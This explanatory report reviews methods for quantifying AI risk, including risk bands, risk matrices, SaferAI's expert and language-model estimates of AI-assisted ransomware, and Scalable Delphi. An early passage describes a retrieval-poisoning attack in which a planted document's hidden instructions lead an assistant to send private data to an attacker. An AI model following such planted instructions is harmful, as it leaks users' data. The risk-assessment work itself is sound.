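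The assessors also consider harm from both competence and incompetence. A coding assistant could leave a security hole in a program by mistake, or it could help a thief find one. The combination can be worse than either alone, because a system that plans well but doesn't understand side effects may carry out an unsafe plan efficiently. In deeper assessments, the assessors also examine combinations of items, such as reasoning skill, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access, which could together allow an attack that would be impossible if any one were missing.

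Next, the assessors trace the path from each hazard to a harm. When they work forwards, as in an event tree, they start with a characteristic of the system. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, that characteristic is an assistant's ability to add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant stores the document, retrieves it later while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker.

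The assessors would start with the leaked data and work backwards, as in a fault tree, asking how it could have got out. This might lead them to the planted document, but also to an employee who asked the assistant to "send the file to everyone involved". Someone who started from the reference library would probably not have thought of the employee's request.

The assessors use a list of mechanisms to work out how a harm could spread. For instance, a medical system's small errors could add up to large disadvantages for one group of patients. Other hospitals could then adopt similar systems that make the same errors, and doctors could come to rely on the systems.

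### Bands and the report card

The assessors give each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer these bands over exact figures to avoid false precision.

The severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of harm. The steps get larger because Wisakanto and colleagues think that harms from AI can cascade through society. They set the start of each level after the first by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, beginning with 21, and rounding the result. Level 3, for example, starts at 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700, and level 4 at 714 × 55 = 39,270, or about 40,000.

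Likelihood level 8 covers probabilities from 10% to 100%, level 7 covers 1% to 10%, and most of the lower levels continue down by factors of ten. Familiar events help assessors judge the scale. Rolling a six on a die falls in level 8, and a random person's chance of being struck by lightning in a given year falls in level 2.

If a team does the assessment and its members' estimates differ a lot, they reconsider them in a process adapted from the Delphi technique. The final figure is the highest well-justified estimate that remains.

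The spreadsheet converts each pair of levels into a single risk level from 0 to 9. A report card shows the highest risk level for each group of characteristics and for the system as a whole. It also breaks the results down by six kinds of damage to society, such as governance breakdown and the failure of critical infrastructure. The card comes with a table that counts the scenarios at each combination of levels and a log of the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind them. The log is a clear improvement on the reactor study, whose calculations reviewers could hardly follow.

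Choosing the highest estimate protects against complacency, but it brings back a problem that Lewis's group identified. Cautious choices raise the result and overlooked scenarios lower it, both by unknown amounts, so a reader of the report card can't tell which effect is larger.

The card also doesn't show how risks add up. Suppose a system has 20 independent scenarios, each with a one-in-200 chance of killing 1,000 people. Each scenario has a risk level of 5, so the card shows 5, but the chance that at least one of them happens is almost 10%, which would give a risk level of 6. A reader would have to notice the 20 entries in the accompanying table to realize that the combined risk is higher.

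### Multiplying three guesses

To find the likelihood of a scenario, assessors divide it into steps and estimate each one, given that the previous steps have happened. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

Suppose the scenario is that someone uses a model to sabotage a city's water supply within a year. The assessors think there is a 30% chance that the model is capable of helping, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it for this purpose, and a 2% chance that the misuse leads to serious harm:

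0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0006

This is about one chance in 1,700, or likelihood level 5. Risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks also multiply the probabilities of successive steps.

All three figures are hard to estimate, and an error of a factor of three in each would not be surprising. If all the errors go in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

| | Capability exists | Misuse | Harm | Result | Likelihood level |
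|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values if each estimate was three times too high | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0067 | 0.00002 | 4 |
| Estimates | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 5 |
| True values if each estimate was three times too low | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.0162 | 7 |

The true probability could therefore be anywhere from about one in 45,000 to one in 62. If the errors were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be a three-in-four chance that they partly cancelled, leaving only a threefold error. But the errors may well share a cause. An assessor who underestimates how good the model is at chemistry will probably also underestimate the chance that it can help, how many people will find it worth misusing and how often they will succeed.

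The result also depends on the number of attempts. If 2% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and 50 people each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The result is then 0.019, about 32 times as high as for a single attempt. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how often each step has an opportunity to occur, but this is easy to forget when using the short formula.

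Dividing a scenario into steps still helps a lot, because assessors can use evidence about a single step. Suppose testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts. Assessors can learn little from that about the chance of a poisoned water supply, but they can use it to estimate the chance that an attacker gets past the filter. They also need to consider whether real attackers would be more or less skilled than the testers.

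### The trouble with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that converts likelihood and severity into a risk level. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended this technique, among others. Touzet and colleagues note that the UK government also uses one, in its National Risk Register, to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

Risk matrices have a known fault, which is easiest to see in a very simple matrix. Suppose a company sets cut-offs at a 10% likelihood and a $10 million loss. It rates a risk "high" if it exceeds both, "medium" if it exceeds one and "low" if it exceeds neither.

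| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data leak | 9% | $90 million | Medium | $8.1 million |
| A service failure | 11% | $11 million | High | $1.21 million |

A company that starts with its highest-rated risks would deal with the service failure first, although the expected loss from the data leak is more than six times larger. The leak's likelihood is just below the likelihood cut-off, and the matrix does not account for its severity being nine times the severity cut-off.

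The finer bands of Wisakanto and colleagues only partly fix this. Both losses fall in severity level 1, which runs from $10 million to $200 million. Their likelihoods fall in levels 7 and 8, and the table gives both risks a level of 4. The table no longer ranks them in the wrong order, but it rates two very different risks as equal.

The risk levels still rank other pairs of risks in the wrong order. A 90% chance of losing $6 billion has a risk level of 5, while a 1.1% chance of losing $7.5 billion has a risk level of 6, because severity level 3 starts at $7 billion. The expected losses are $5.4 billion and about $83 million, so the lower-rated risk has an expected loss about 65 times larger.

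More bands would make such errors smaller, but some would remain as long as the matrix treated everything within a band alike. A simple solution is to rank the scenarios by the estimates themselves and use the matrix only to display them. If the assessors can't estimate a probability more precisely than 1% to 10%, they can give the expected loss as a range, which for a loss of $1 billion would be $10 million to $100 million.

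A company can reasonably rank risks by more than expected loss, because it may care especially about losses from which nobody could recover. But that concern can't justify the ranking in the last example, where the two losses are nearly the same size.

### Whether anyone can list the ways AI could fail

A more basic objection is that assessors can't estimate the probability of a failure they haven't thought of. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that AI developers can't do this for the most capable AI systems. These systems have many uses in open-ended environments, their decision-making is hard to inspect, and their failures can look like correct answers.

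Rasmussen's team couldn't prove that its list of accidents was complete either, but it had a good physical reason to think that it had missed little. A reactor can release a large amount of radioactive material only if its fuel melts, and engineers know what can make fuel melt. Analysts can therefore work backwards from melting to find even strange accidents. But a general-purpose AI model could contribute to a fraud, an epidemic or a bank run, and these have no single physical event in common that an analyst could start from.

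Wisakanto and colleagues agree that it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could spontaneously rewrite its own logic. They therefore propose that assessors sample the possible hazards systematically. The four headings are meant to be general enough to apply to any AI system. The specific hazards under each heading are examples, and assessors add others from incident databases, specialists and established lists of cyberattack methods.

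This approach favors breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They accept that their method can't fully address unknown unknowns, and they advise companies to combine it with others, such as safety cases and attempts by testers to make the system misbehave. Jackson and colleagues describe the result as robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, so their endorsement isn't independent.

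Working through the four headings would probably help companies that examine only a few familiar dangers find more. Lewis and colleagues also held that no set of fault trees can be mathematically complete, but they thought analysts should be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that they had omitted only small contributions to the risk. Wisakanto and colleagues offer no way to show this. A bank run would fit under "impact domains", but the heading doesn't ensure that anyone will think of one. Each assessor decides when they have searched thoroughly enough and writes down why.

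A company could roughly estimate how many serious scenarios it has missed by having two teams assess the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30, and 20 of them are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios, which suggests that it finds about half of all scenarios. Its 30 would then imply a total of about 60, and since the teams have found 50 between them, about 10 are missing. This assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice both teams would use the same headings and examples and would tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing would probably be higher.

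## Nine security experts estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Any method that multiplies probabilities needs somebody to supply them. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate probabilities for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then made them again. The study is one of the most detailed attempts so far to quantify a risk from AI.

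### A pilot with a single probability

SaferAI started with a much smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), in which it tried to convert scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, into the probability that part of an attack succeeds. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, which gives a rough measure of difficulty.

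In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a large American company's network, installs malicious software and steals data or money. The experts considered only one of the scenario's six parts, the chance that the group successfully makes and installs the software. Professional forecasters had already put this chance at 25% without AI. The experts estimated how much higher it would be if the group had an AI model that could solve a particular puzzle but none harder. They did this for five puzzles, which the fastest teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

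The researchers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. Two more had misunderstood the question, so the researchers excluded their answers, which left only five people's estimates for the harder puzzles. The experts had only 15 minutes for each puzzle: seven and a half to read the material and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

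On average, the experts thought that the AI models of the time would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The second range is so wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. On the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two remaining members of the other both gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. The second group argued, in effect, that a real attack involves many messy problems at once, while a competition puzzle is a tidy, isolated one. They also thought few criminals know how to use AI models well.

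On the fourth puzzle, discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. On the second and third puzzles, the gap shrank slightly. If the researchers had convened only one group, they would have seen a few experts in near agreement and might have trusted the result too much.

Testing models on more puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both groups accepted that the model could solve the puzzle but differed over what this meant for real crime. Murray and colleagues recommend evidence closer to real crime, such as uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI. They also report that participants kept asking about details the scenario left out, such as how well the company defended itself and how long the criminals had. Some participants felt pushed to give a higher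 estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

### From one probability to a full risk model

In December 2025 the team published two papers on a fuller version. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it. The method has six steps:

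1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Divide each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when AI gives criminals no meaningful help.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change for models at different levels of ability. The change from the baseline is the uplift.
6. Combine the answers into a total.

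First, the team listed types of attacker, target and attack, which could combine in 560 ways. It kept nine scenarios, favouring attacks that were already common and that it expected AI to affect. The human experts made estimates for only one of the nine, and language models simulating experts made the rest. In the human experts' scenario, a group of about ten criminals with roughly $1 million attacks businesses with 75 to 250 employees, hoping for an average ransom of about $100,000.

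Each scenario has four factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year in dollars. Separating the factors is useful because AI could affect them in different ways. For example, it might lead new groups to start attacking without making any of them more skilful, or let existing groups attack more often.

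The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because an attack has several steps and the model assumes that all of them must succeed. If an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises the chance for each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, nearly twice as often.

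### Where the baseline comes from

The team built its baseline from crime statistics, news reports and past cases. Its estimate of the number of criminal groups required a lot of guesswork. The team started with an assumed 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with other people's ransomware, and narrowed this down:

- About 200 of them are groups of the right size.
- 40% of those groups, or 80, attack businesses of the right size.
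- 40% of those, or 32, both lock the victim's data and steal a copy.
- 29% of those, or about nine, break in by the route in the scenario.

The team rounded this to 10, with a range from 1 to 40. The figure of 40% for groups that both lock and steal data came from a single website, which the team chose because it had the most directly usable number. Other sources reported that more than 80% of ransomware cases involved stolen data, although some of those criminals may not have locked anything. Using 80% would have given about 19 groups and doubled the estimated damage.

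The number of attempts was even harder to estimate. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. If about 3,000 people carry out these attacks, each would have made more than 160,000 attempts. The team suspected that such statistics count every scam email or automated scan. They settled on 200 attempts per group, with a range from 75 to 500, after considering how long an attack takes and how many succeed.

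An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team altered three of the 12 probabilities in one model and wrote false reasons for them. The reviewer, who knew that some of the figures might be false, questioned all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works, at least for cyberattacks.

This is encouraging, but the reviewer's corrections were not always large. The team had raised one probability from 50% to 85%, and he called the new figure "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The paper also gives his comments only on the three altered figures, so readers can't tell whether he would have questioned the genuine ones just as often.

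### Two tests as indicators

For the fourth step, the team used Cybench again and added BountyBench, which consists of real security holes from programmes that pay people to report them. The team wanted tests that researchers already trusted, that the best models still scored well below the maximum on, and that had tasks it could rank by difficulty. Most tests did not qualify, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to mark answers.

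The team then matched each factor with one of the two tests and chose five tasks from each test, ranging from easy to hard, for the human experts. It skipped any probability with a baseline of at least 85%, since AI could hardly raise it. The ransomware scenario had ten factors left to estimate, so each expert had 50 questions to answer.

In a typical question, the experts estimated the value of a factor if a certain task were the hardest that a model could solve. This meant that the model solved it, along with all the easier tasks, at least nine times out of ten. The experts could consider what else such a model could probably do, and they assumed that the criminals had full access to it, without safeguards.

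### Four answers to every question

The experts followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi technique. They first studied the material and answered alone, giving their reasons. They then met online to discuss their answers, with superforecasters leading the discussion and asking them to explain their reasoning. Afterwards they answered again alone, and the team combined these second answers mathematically. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the experts didn't have to agree or change their minds.

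SaferAI approached 43 experts who had a record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. The low number is understandable, because the method can require up to a month of part-time work on one scenario from people who know both AI and cybersecurity.

For each of the 50 questions, the experts gave four answers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
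3. their best guess
4. how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lay between the lowest and the highest

The protocol's designers chose this format to reduce overconfidence. People who have to give a range they are 90% sure of tend to make it too narrow. Under IDEA, they instead choose a range and then say how sure they are of it. They also consider both extremes before settling on a best guess.

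### Turning ranges into averages

The best guess isn't enough to calculate expected damage, because the values above it may extend much further than the values below it. Suppose an expert thinks that five criminal groups is the most likely number, but that there could be as few as two or as many as 20. For quantities like this, the team uses the PERT distribution, a smooth curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

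(a + 4m + b) / 6 = (2 + 4 × 5 + 20) / 6 = 7

The mean is 7, higher than the expert's best guess of 5, because 20 is much further from 5 than 2 is. A total calculated from best guesses alone would therefore be too low whenever experts think things could turn out much worse than they expect. For probabilities, the team uses a related curve that stays between 0 and 1.

The calculation above treats 2 and 20 as absolute limits. If the expert is only 80% confident in the range, a computer fits a wider curve that puts some probability outside it. For example, if this curve ran from 0 to 34, the mean would be 9. An expert who is less confident in the range can therefore have a higher mean, even with the same best guess.

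The team combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one of the experts at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get the total damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution for the total.

The computer uses one expert at a time because someone who expects AI to help criminals in one way often expects it to help them in others. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double all four factors, which would multiply the damage by 16, and another thinks it will change nothing. If the computer draws all four values from the same expert, half of the results will be 16 times the baseline and half will equal it, for an average of 8.5 times the baseline. If it chose an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5 times the baseline, and the full sixteenfold increase would occur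 only one time in 16.

### A worked total

The following figures are invented, but they go through the same calculation as the team's. For simplicity, each factor has a single average value.

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 21% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 44% |
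| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 | 17% |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $28.8 million | 2.88 | 100% |

No factor has even doubled, but the total has almost tripled.

The dollar amount each factor adds depends on the order of the changes, so the shares in the last column aren't based on dollar amounts. If the chance of success rises first, it adds $6 million to the baseline of $10 million. If it rises last, after the other three factors have brought the total to $18 million, it adds $10.8 million. The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

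Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.470 and that of 2.88 is 1.058, so the chance of success accounts for 0.470 / 1.058, or about 44%, of the rise, whatever the order. The team calculates its shares this way. A company that saw this table might focus on making its model less useful for carrying out attacks, since that would do more good than discouraging new groups.

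The $28.8 million total assumes that criminals can use all of the model's capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version of the estimate could multiply by the probability that criminals get round the safeguards. That factor should apply only to the $18.8 million increase, because criminals can still attack without AI. If the safeguards hold 90% of the time, the expected damage is $10 million + 0.1 × $18.8 million, or about $11.9 million. Multiplying the whole total by 0.1 would give $2.9 million, which wrongly assumes that the model's safeguards also prevent most ordinary ransomware damage.

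### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Part of the reason is that a step that already succeeds 60% of the time can become at most 1.67 times as likely to succeed, while an expert can predict 100 times as many attacks. The experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring many new groups into the business. Some doubted it, because newcomers mainly need a reputation and contacts with other criminals, which an AI model can't supply. Others expected newcomers to manage on their own. Several thought that AI would save criminals a lot of time, but it was unclear whether criminals would use that time to attack more often, since this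 might attract the police.

The experts disagreed most about a few probabilities, including the probability that the victim pays. Some thought that AI could help criminals write more persuasive demands, especially in a foreign language. Others replied that payment depends mostly on company policy, and that the police have professional negotiators. The tests measure hacking skill, and many experts found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from them. The two skills tended to improve together in earlier models, which learned mainly by predicting text, but some newer training methods can make a model much better at programming and hardly any better at writing.

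The team also checked whether experts were less sure when their best guesses were far from the group's average. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between that distance and the width of their ranges. A correlation of 1 would mean the expert always gave wider ranges when further from the average, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

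This check is based on the idea that someone who disagrees with eight equally well-informed colleagues should suspect they've made a mistake. An expert who scored 0.08 apparently gave this possibility little weight. But the experts may not have been equally well informed, and someone who has investigated dozens of ransomware cases could be justified in confidently disagreeing with the rest. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone was calibrated, since the whole group could be wrong.

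Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline, though nothing suggested that AI would make criminals so much less effective. The team suspects that the expert ignored the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one factor, which implies that a much more capable model would make no difference.

Such mistakes matter because the factors are multiplied. In the worked example, an expert who put the number of attempts at a third of the baseline, instead of 25, would reach a total of about $7.7 million, which is less than the damage without AI, even if the expert thought AI would increase every other factor. With nine experts, one in nine of the simulated totals would include the mistake.

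High estimates also had a large effect. In the simulation based on the human experts' answers, a few very high results pulled the average damage with AI above at least three-quarters of the individual results.

### Matching a real model to the experts' answers

The experts considered hypothetical models that could solve every task up to a certain point and nothing harder. Real models can solve a hard task and fail easier ones. The best system in the published BountyBench results had solved five tasks, which came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. To convert this into a single level, the team added the five positions to get 113. It then added up the positions from the easiest task, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, and stopped at 14, where the sum was 105, because adding 15 would have taken it past 113. The team therefore treated the system as if it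 could solve exactly the first 14 tasks.

The human experts had considered only five tasks from each test, so the team also had to round a model's ability to one of those tasks. On Cybench, the team judged that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best models at the time, could solve puzzles that had taken the fastest human team up to about 45 minutes. It had to round down to a puzzle that took 11 minutes, the nearest easier one the experts had considered. The human estimate for late-2025 models is therefore probably too low, at least for the factors that depend on Cybench.

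The experts also did not consider any model more capable than one that could solve the hardest of the chosen tasks. Any two models that can solve it therefore get the same risk estimate, even if one is far better at real attacks. Commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team's post about the work, a critic doubted that test scores reveal much about the potential impact of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The team agreed that relying on two tests was probably the main limitation. It said that some experts had found the tasks irrelevant to the attack steps they were estimating, and that it was adding other indicators, such as trials in simulated computer networks.

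A similar project, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, models the risk that AI helps people create self-spreading programs that destroy data. It divides the risk into what attackers can do, whether they are willing to do it and how much damage would follow. GovAI surveyed security experts and forecasters in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, so their answers may already need updating too.

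### Changing defences and rare disasters

SaferAI's nine experts were a convenience sample of people the team could reach and persuade, so their average estimate may differ from the profession's. A larger panel would help with this, but it would not make the baseline more accurate, because criminals don't publish their failures and companies often hide attacks or never notice them. If the baseline is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated damage in dollars will be too, even if the experts judge the uplift well.

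The model also leaves out how defenders respond. The team expects attackers to adopt AI faster, which seems reasonable in the short term, but defenders' response could have a large effect. If defenders in the worked example used AI to cut the attackers' chance of success from 8% to 4%, the expected damage would halve to $14.4 million. At about 2.8%, it would return to the baseline. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a related reason why thresholds for dangerous hacking skills are hard to set: a model that can find a security hole for an attacker can also find it for a defender, who may repair it first.

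Some omissions probably make the estimates too low. The experts gave ranges for average values, and few people can judge intuitively how much a very rare, very expensive attack adds to an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such attacks separately. They also acknowledge that the model doesn't account for how a higher chance of success might attract more criminals.

### The case for publishing the numbers

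The team knows its figures are weak and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. For now, it thinks the models can help people compare risks and decide which to address first. Reactor safety studies have also been more useful for their comparisons than for their absolute figures.

Its main argument for publishing the numbers anyway is that they show exactly where people disagree. Two experts may agree that AI will triple ransomware damage, but one may expect three times as many attacks while the other expects the same number of attacks to succeed three times as often. These experts should recommend different safeguards. Estimating the four factors separately reveals this difference, which a single estimate of total damage would hide.

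This is a good reason to publish the estimates, though it doesn't show that they are accurate. Finding a disagreement helps only if someone then collects the evidence to resolve it. The pilot exposed a clear disagreement about what competition puzzles reveal, but nine months later the team was still relying partly on the same puzzles.

Numerical estimates can also turn out to be visibly wrong. According to Murray and colleagues, one of the ransomware models predicts that each group will attempt substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, the team will have good reason to revise the model. An increase would be harder to explain, because AI models and criminals' habits are both changing quickly. The team therefore also hopes to publish predictions for uplift studies before they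 begin, since these studies can compare people who have AI with people who don't.

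## Language models in place of human experts

SaferAI's nine cybersecurity experts each answered about 50 questions twice for a single ransomware scenario. If the team's eight other scenarios had needed as many questions, each expert would have had about 450 to answer. Murray and colleagues say that even one scenario takes weeks or months, so a company that releases a model every few months could not repeat the full process for each release.

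Asking experts fewer questions would save time. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the critic who doubted the value of test scores suggested showing experts everything known about a new model and asking how much damage it would do in a year. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that people who answer a broad question may have different attacks in mind, and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. The critic answered that if experts agree on the narrow facts but not on the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combine those facts. SaferAI would like to try both approaches and use the broad answers to check the narrow ones, but it has lacked the time and money.

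For its report, the team kept the narrow questions and had a language model answer most of them.

### Five experts played by one model

Murray and colleagues wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different skills, and had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. For every factor in a scenario, the model received one of the descriptions, the baseline value and a task from a hacking test. It then went through these steps:

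1. It broke the task into the steps needed to solve it and judged how hard they were.
2. It considered what else an AI model that could solve the task would be able to do.
3. It made a first estimate of the factor.
4. It considered how wide its range should be and what that range would imply.
5. It gave its final estimate.

These simulated experts considered ten tasks from each test, twice as many as the human experts did. They answered only once, because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. Human panels usually do benefit from a second round. The simulated experts probably didn't because all five were characters played by one model, so they knew the same things and had little to learn from each other.

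One human expert then looked through all the estimates for implausible ones. This is a fairly weak check, since there were thousands of them.

### Where the simulated and human experts differed

The team could compare the simulated experts with human experts on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because humans had not estimated the others. For probabilities, such as the chance that the attackers get into the network, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

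The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it seems, because both groups started from the same baseline and the 100% ceiling keeps estimates close together even when experts disagree about how useful AI is. Comparing estimates of quantities is a harder test of whether the groups agree.

The disagreement about quantities also changes the total greatly, because the model multiplies the factors. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack were each half the human figures, their total would be one-eighth as large. If all three were 70% lower, it would be about one thirty-seventh as large. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

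The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Only the human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is sensible because nobody has yet seen what criminals would do with such a model.

The language models sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could solve a harder task. This is inconsistent, because their instructions stated that such a model could solve all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack. The human experts may have avoided this mistake only because they saw all the tasks at once and knew that their estimates should rise with difficulty.

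This doesn't prove that the humans were closer to the truth, but a company that has set a limit on expected damage can't use a total that changes tenfold depending on who makes the estimates.

### Results for the nine scenarios

For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of how AI changes the risk come only from simulated experts.

| Scenario | Attackers | Expected damage with the AI of late 2025 |
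|---|---|---|
| Diverting a business's invoice payments by phishing | One amateur | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
| Stealing data with bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | One to three people | Higher |
| Overloading the website of a bank or retailer | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small or medium-sized business | About ten professionals | Higher |
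| Ransomware against a large company | About ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotaging a regional electricity company | A leading state-level hacking unit | Higher |
| Sabotaging a major electricity company | A leading state-level hacking unit | Higher |
| Stealing designs from a weapons maker | A top state hacking unit | Lower |

It would be surprising if AI reduced the damage in two of these scenarios, since attackers who found it unhelpful could stop using it. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the result. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that the AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, and they often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

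The second reason can make an expected rise look like a fall. The baseline number of ransomware groups attacking smaller businesses was 10, with a range from 1 to 40. If these are absolute limits, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12 and gives a range from 10 to 14. The new mean is 12, so the calculation shows 11% fewer groups even though the expert expected 20% more. If the same thing happened to three of the factors, the total would fall by 30%.

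Narrow ranges probably affected other scenarios too, so the seven increases may be too small. A company could check for this by keeping the simulated experts' best guesses, making their ranges proportionally as wide as the baseline's, and repeating the calculation.

The team included two pairs of scenarios to test whether AI lets attackers go after larger targets. For ransomware, the estimates showed no clear sign of this. For electricity companies, they showed more attackers turning to large targets, but a smaller rise in successful attacks on large targets than on small ones. The number of attempts per group was not the main reason for the change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts' stated reason was that more attacks would attract the police and require more equipment.

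SaferAI chose its two tests, BountyBench and Cybench, partly because the best models were still far from solving them. In late 2025 the top published result on BountyBench was 12.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% on Cybench. But Cybench scores were rising quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier that year, had scored 20%.

OpenAI's Astra can find unknown security holes in well-defended targets, so it would presumably solve most of both tests. The team also estimated the risk from AI that reliably solves even the hardest of the chosen tasks. Those estimates are probably a better guide to the models of late 2026, and they are considerably higher than the estimates for late-2025 AI.

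### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested more systematically whether language models can replace a Delphi panel. The first version was published in February 2026 and later expanded. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Fritz also contributed to SaferAI's report, so the two studies are not fully independent.

GPT-5.1 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic each simulated a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each panel went through two Delphi rounds, and between the rounds a model acting as mediator wrote an anonymous summary. The result was the average of the second-round answers.

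Nobody can observe the true chance that an attack would succeed with the help of a hypothetical AI model, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator would have to pass. It should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and it should improve when given more relevant information. Passing both tests would not prove that a method works. As further evidence, they compared the panels with human experts and read the reasons the panels gave.

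For the questions with known answers, they used AI systems' scores on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a test based on 1,507 security holes in open-source software. They removed one score at a time and had the panel estimate it from the others. They repeated the exercise without the names and descriptions of the AI systems and tests. The table gives the correlations between estimated and actual scores in the February version, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

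| Test | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Without names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.92 | 0.94 | About 0.82 |
| Cybench | 0.87 | 0.95 | Near zero or negative |
| CyberGym | Above 0.94 | Above 0.94 | About 0.5 to 0.7 |

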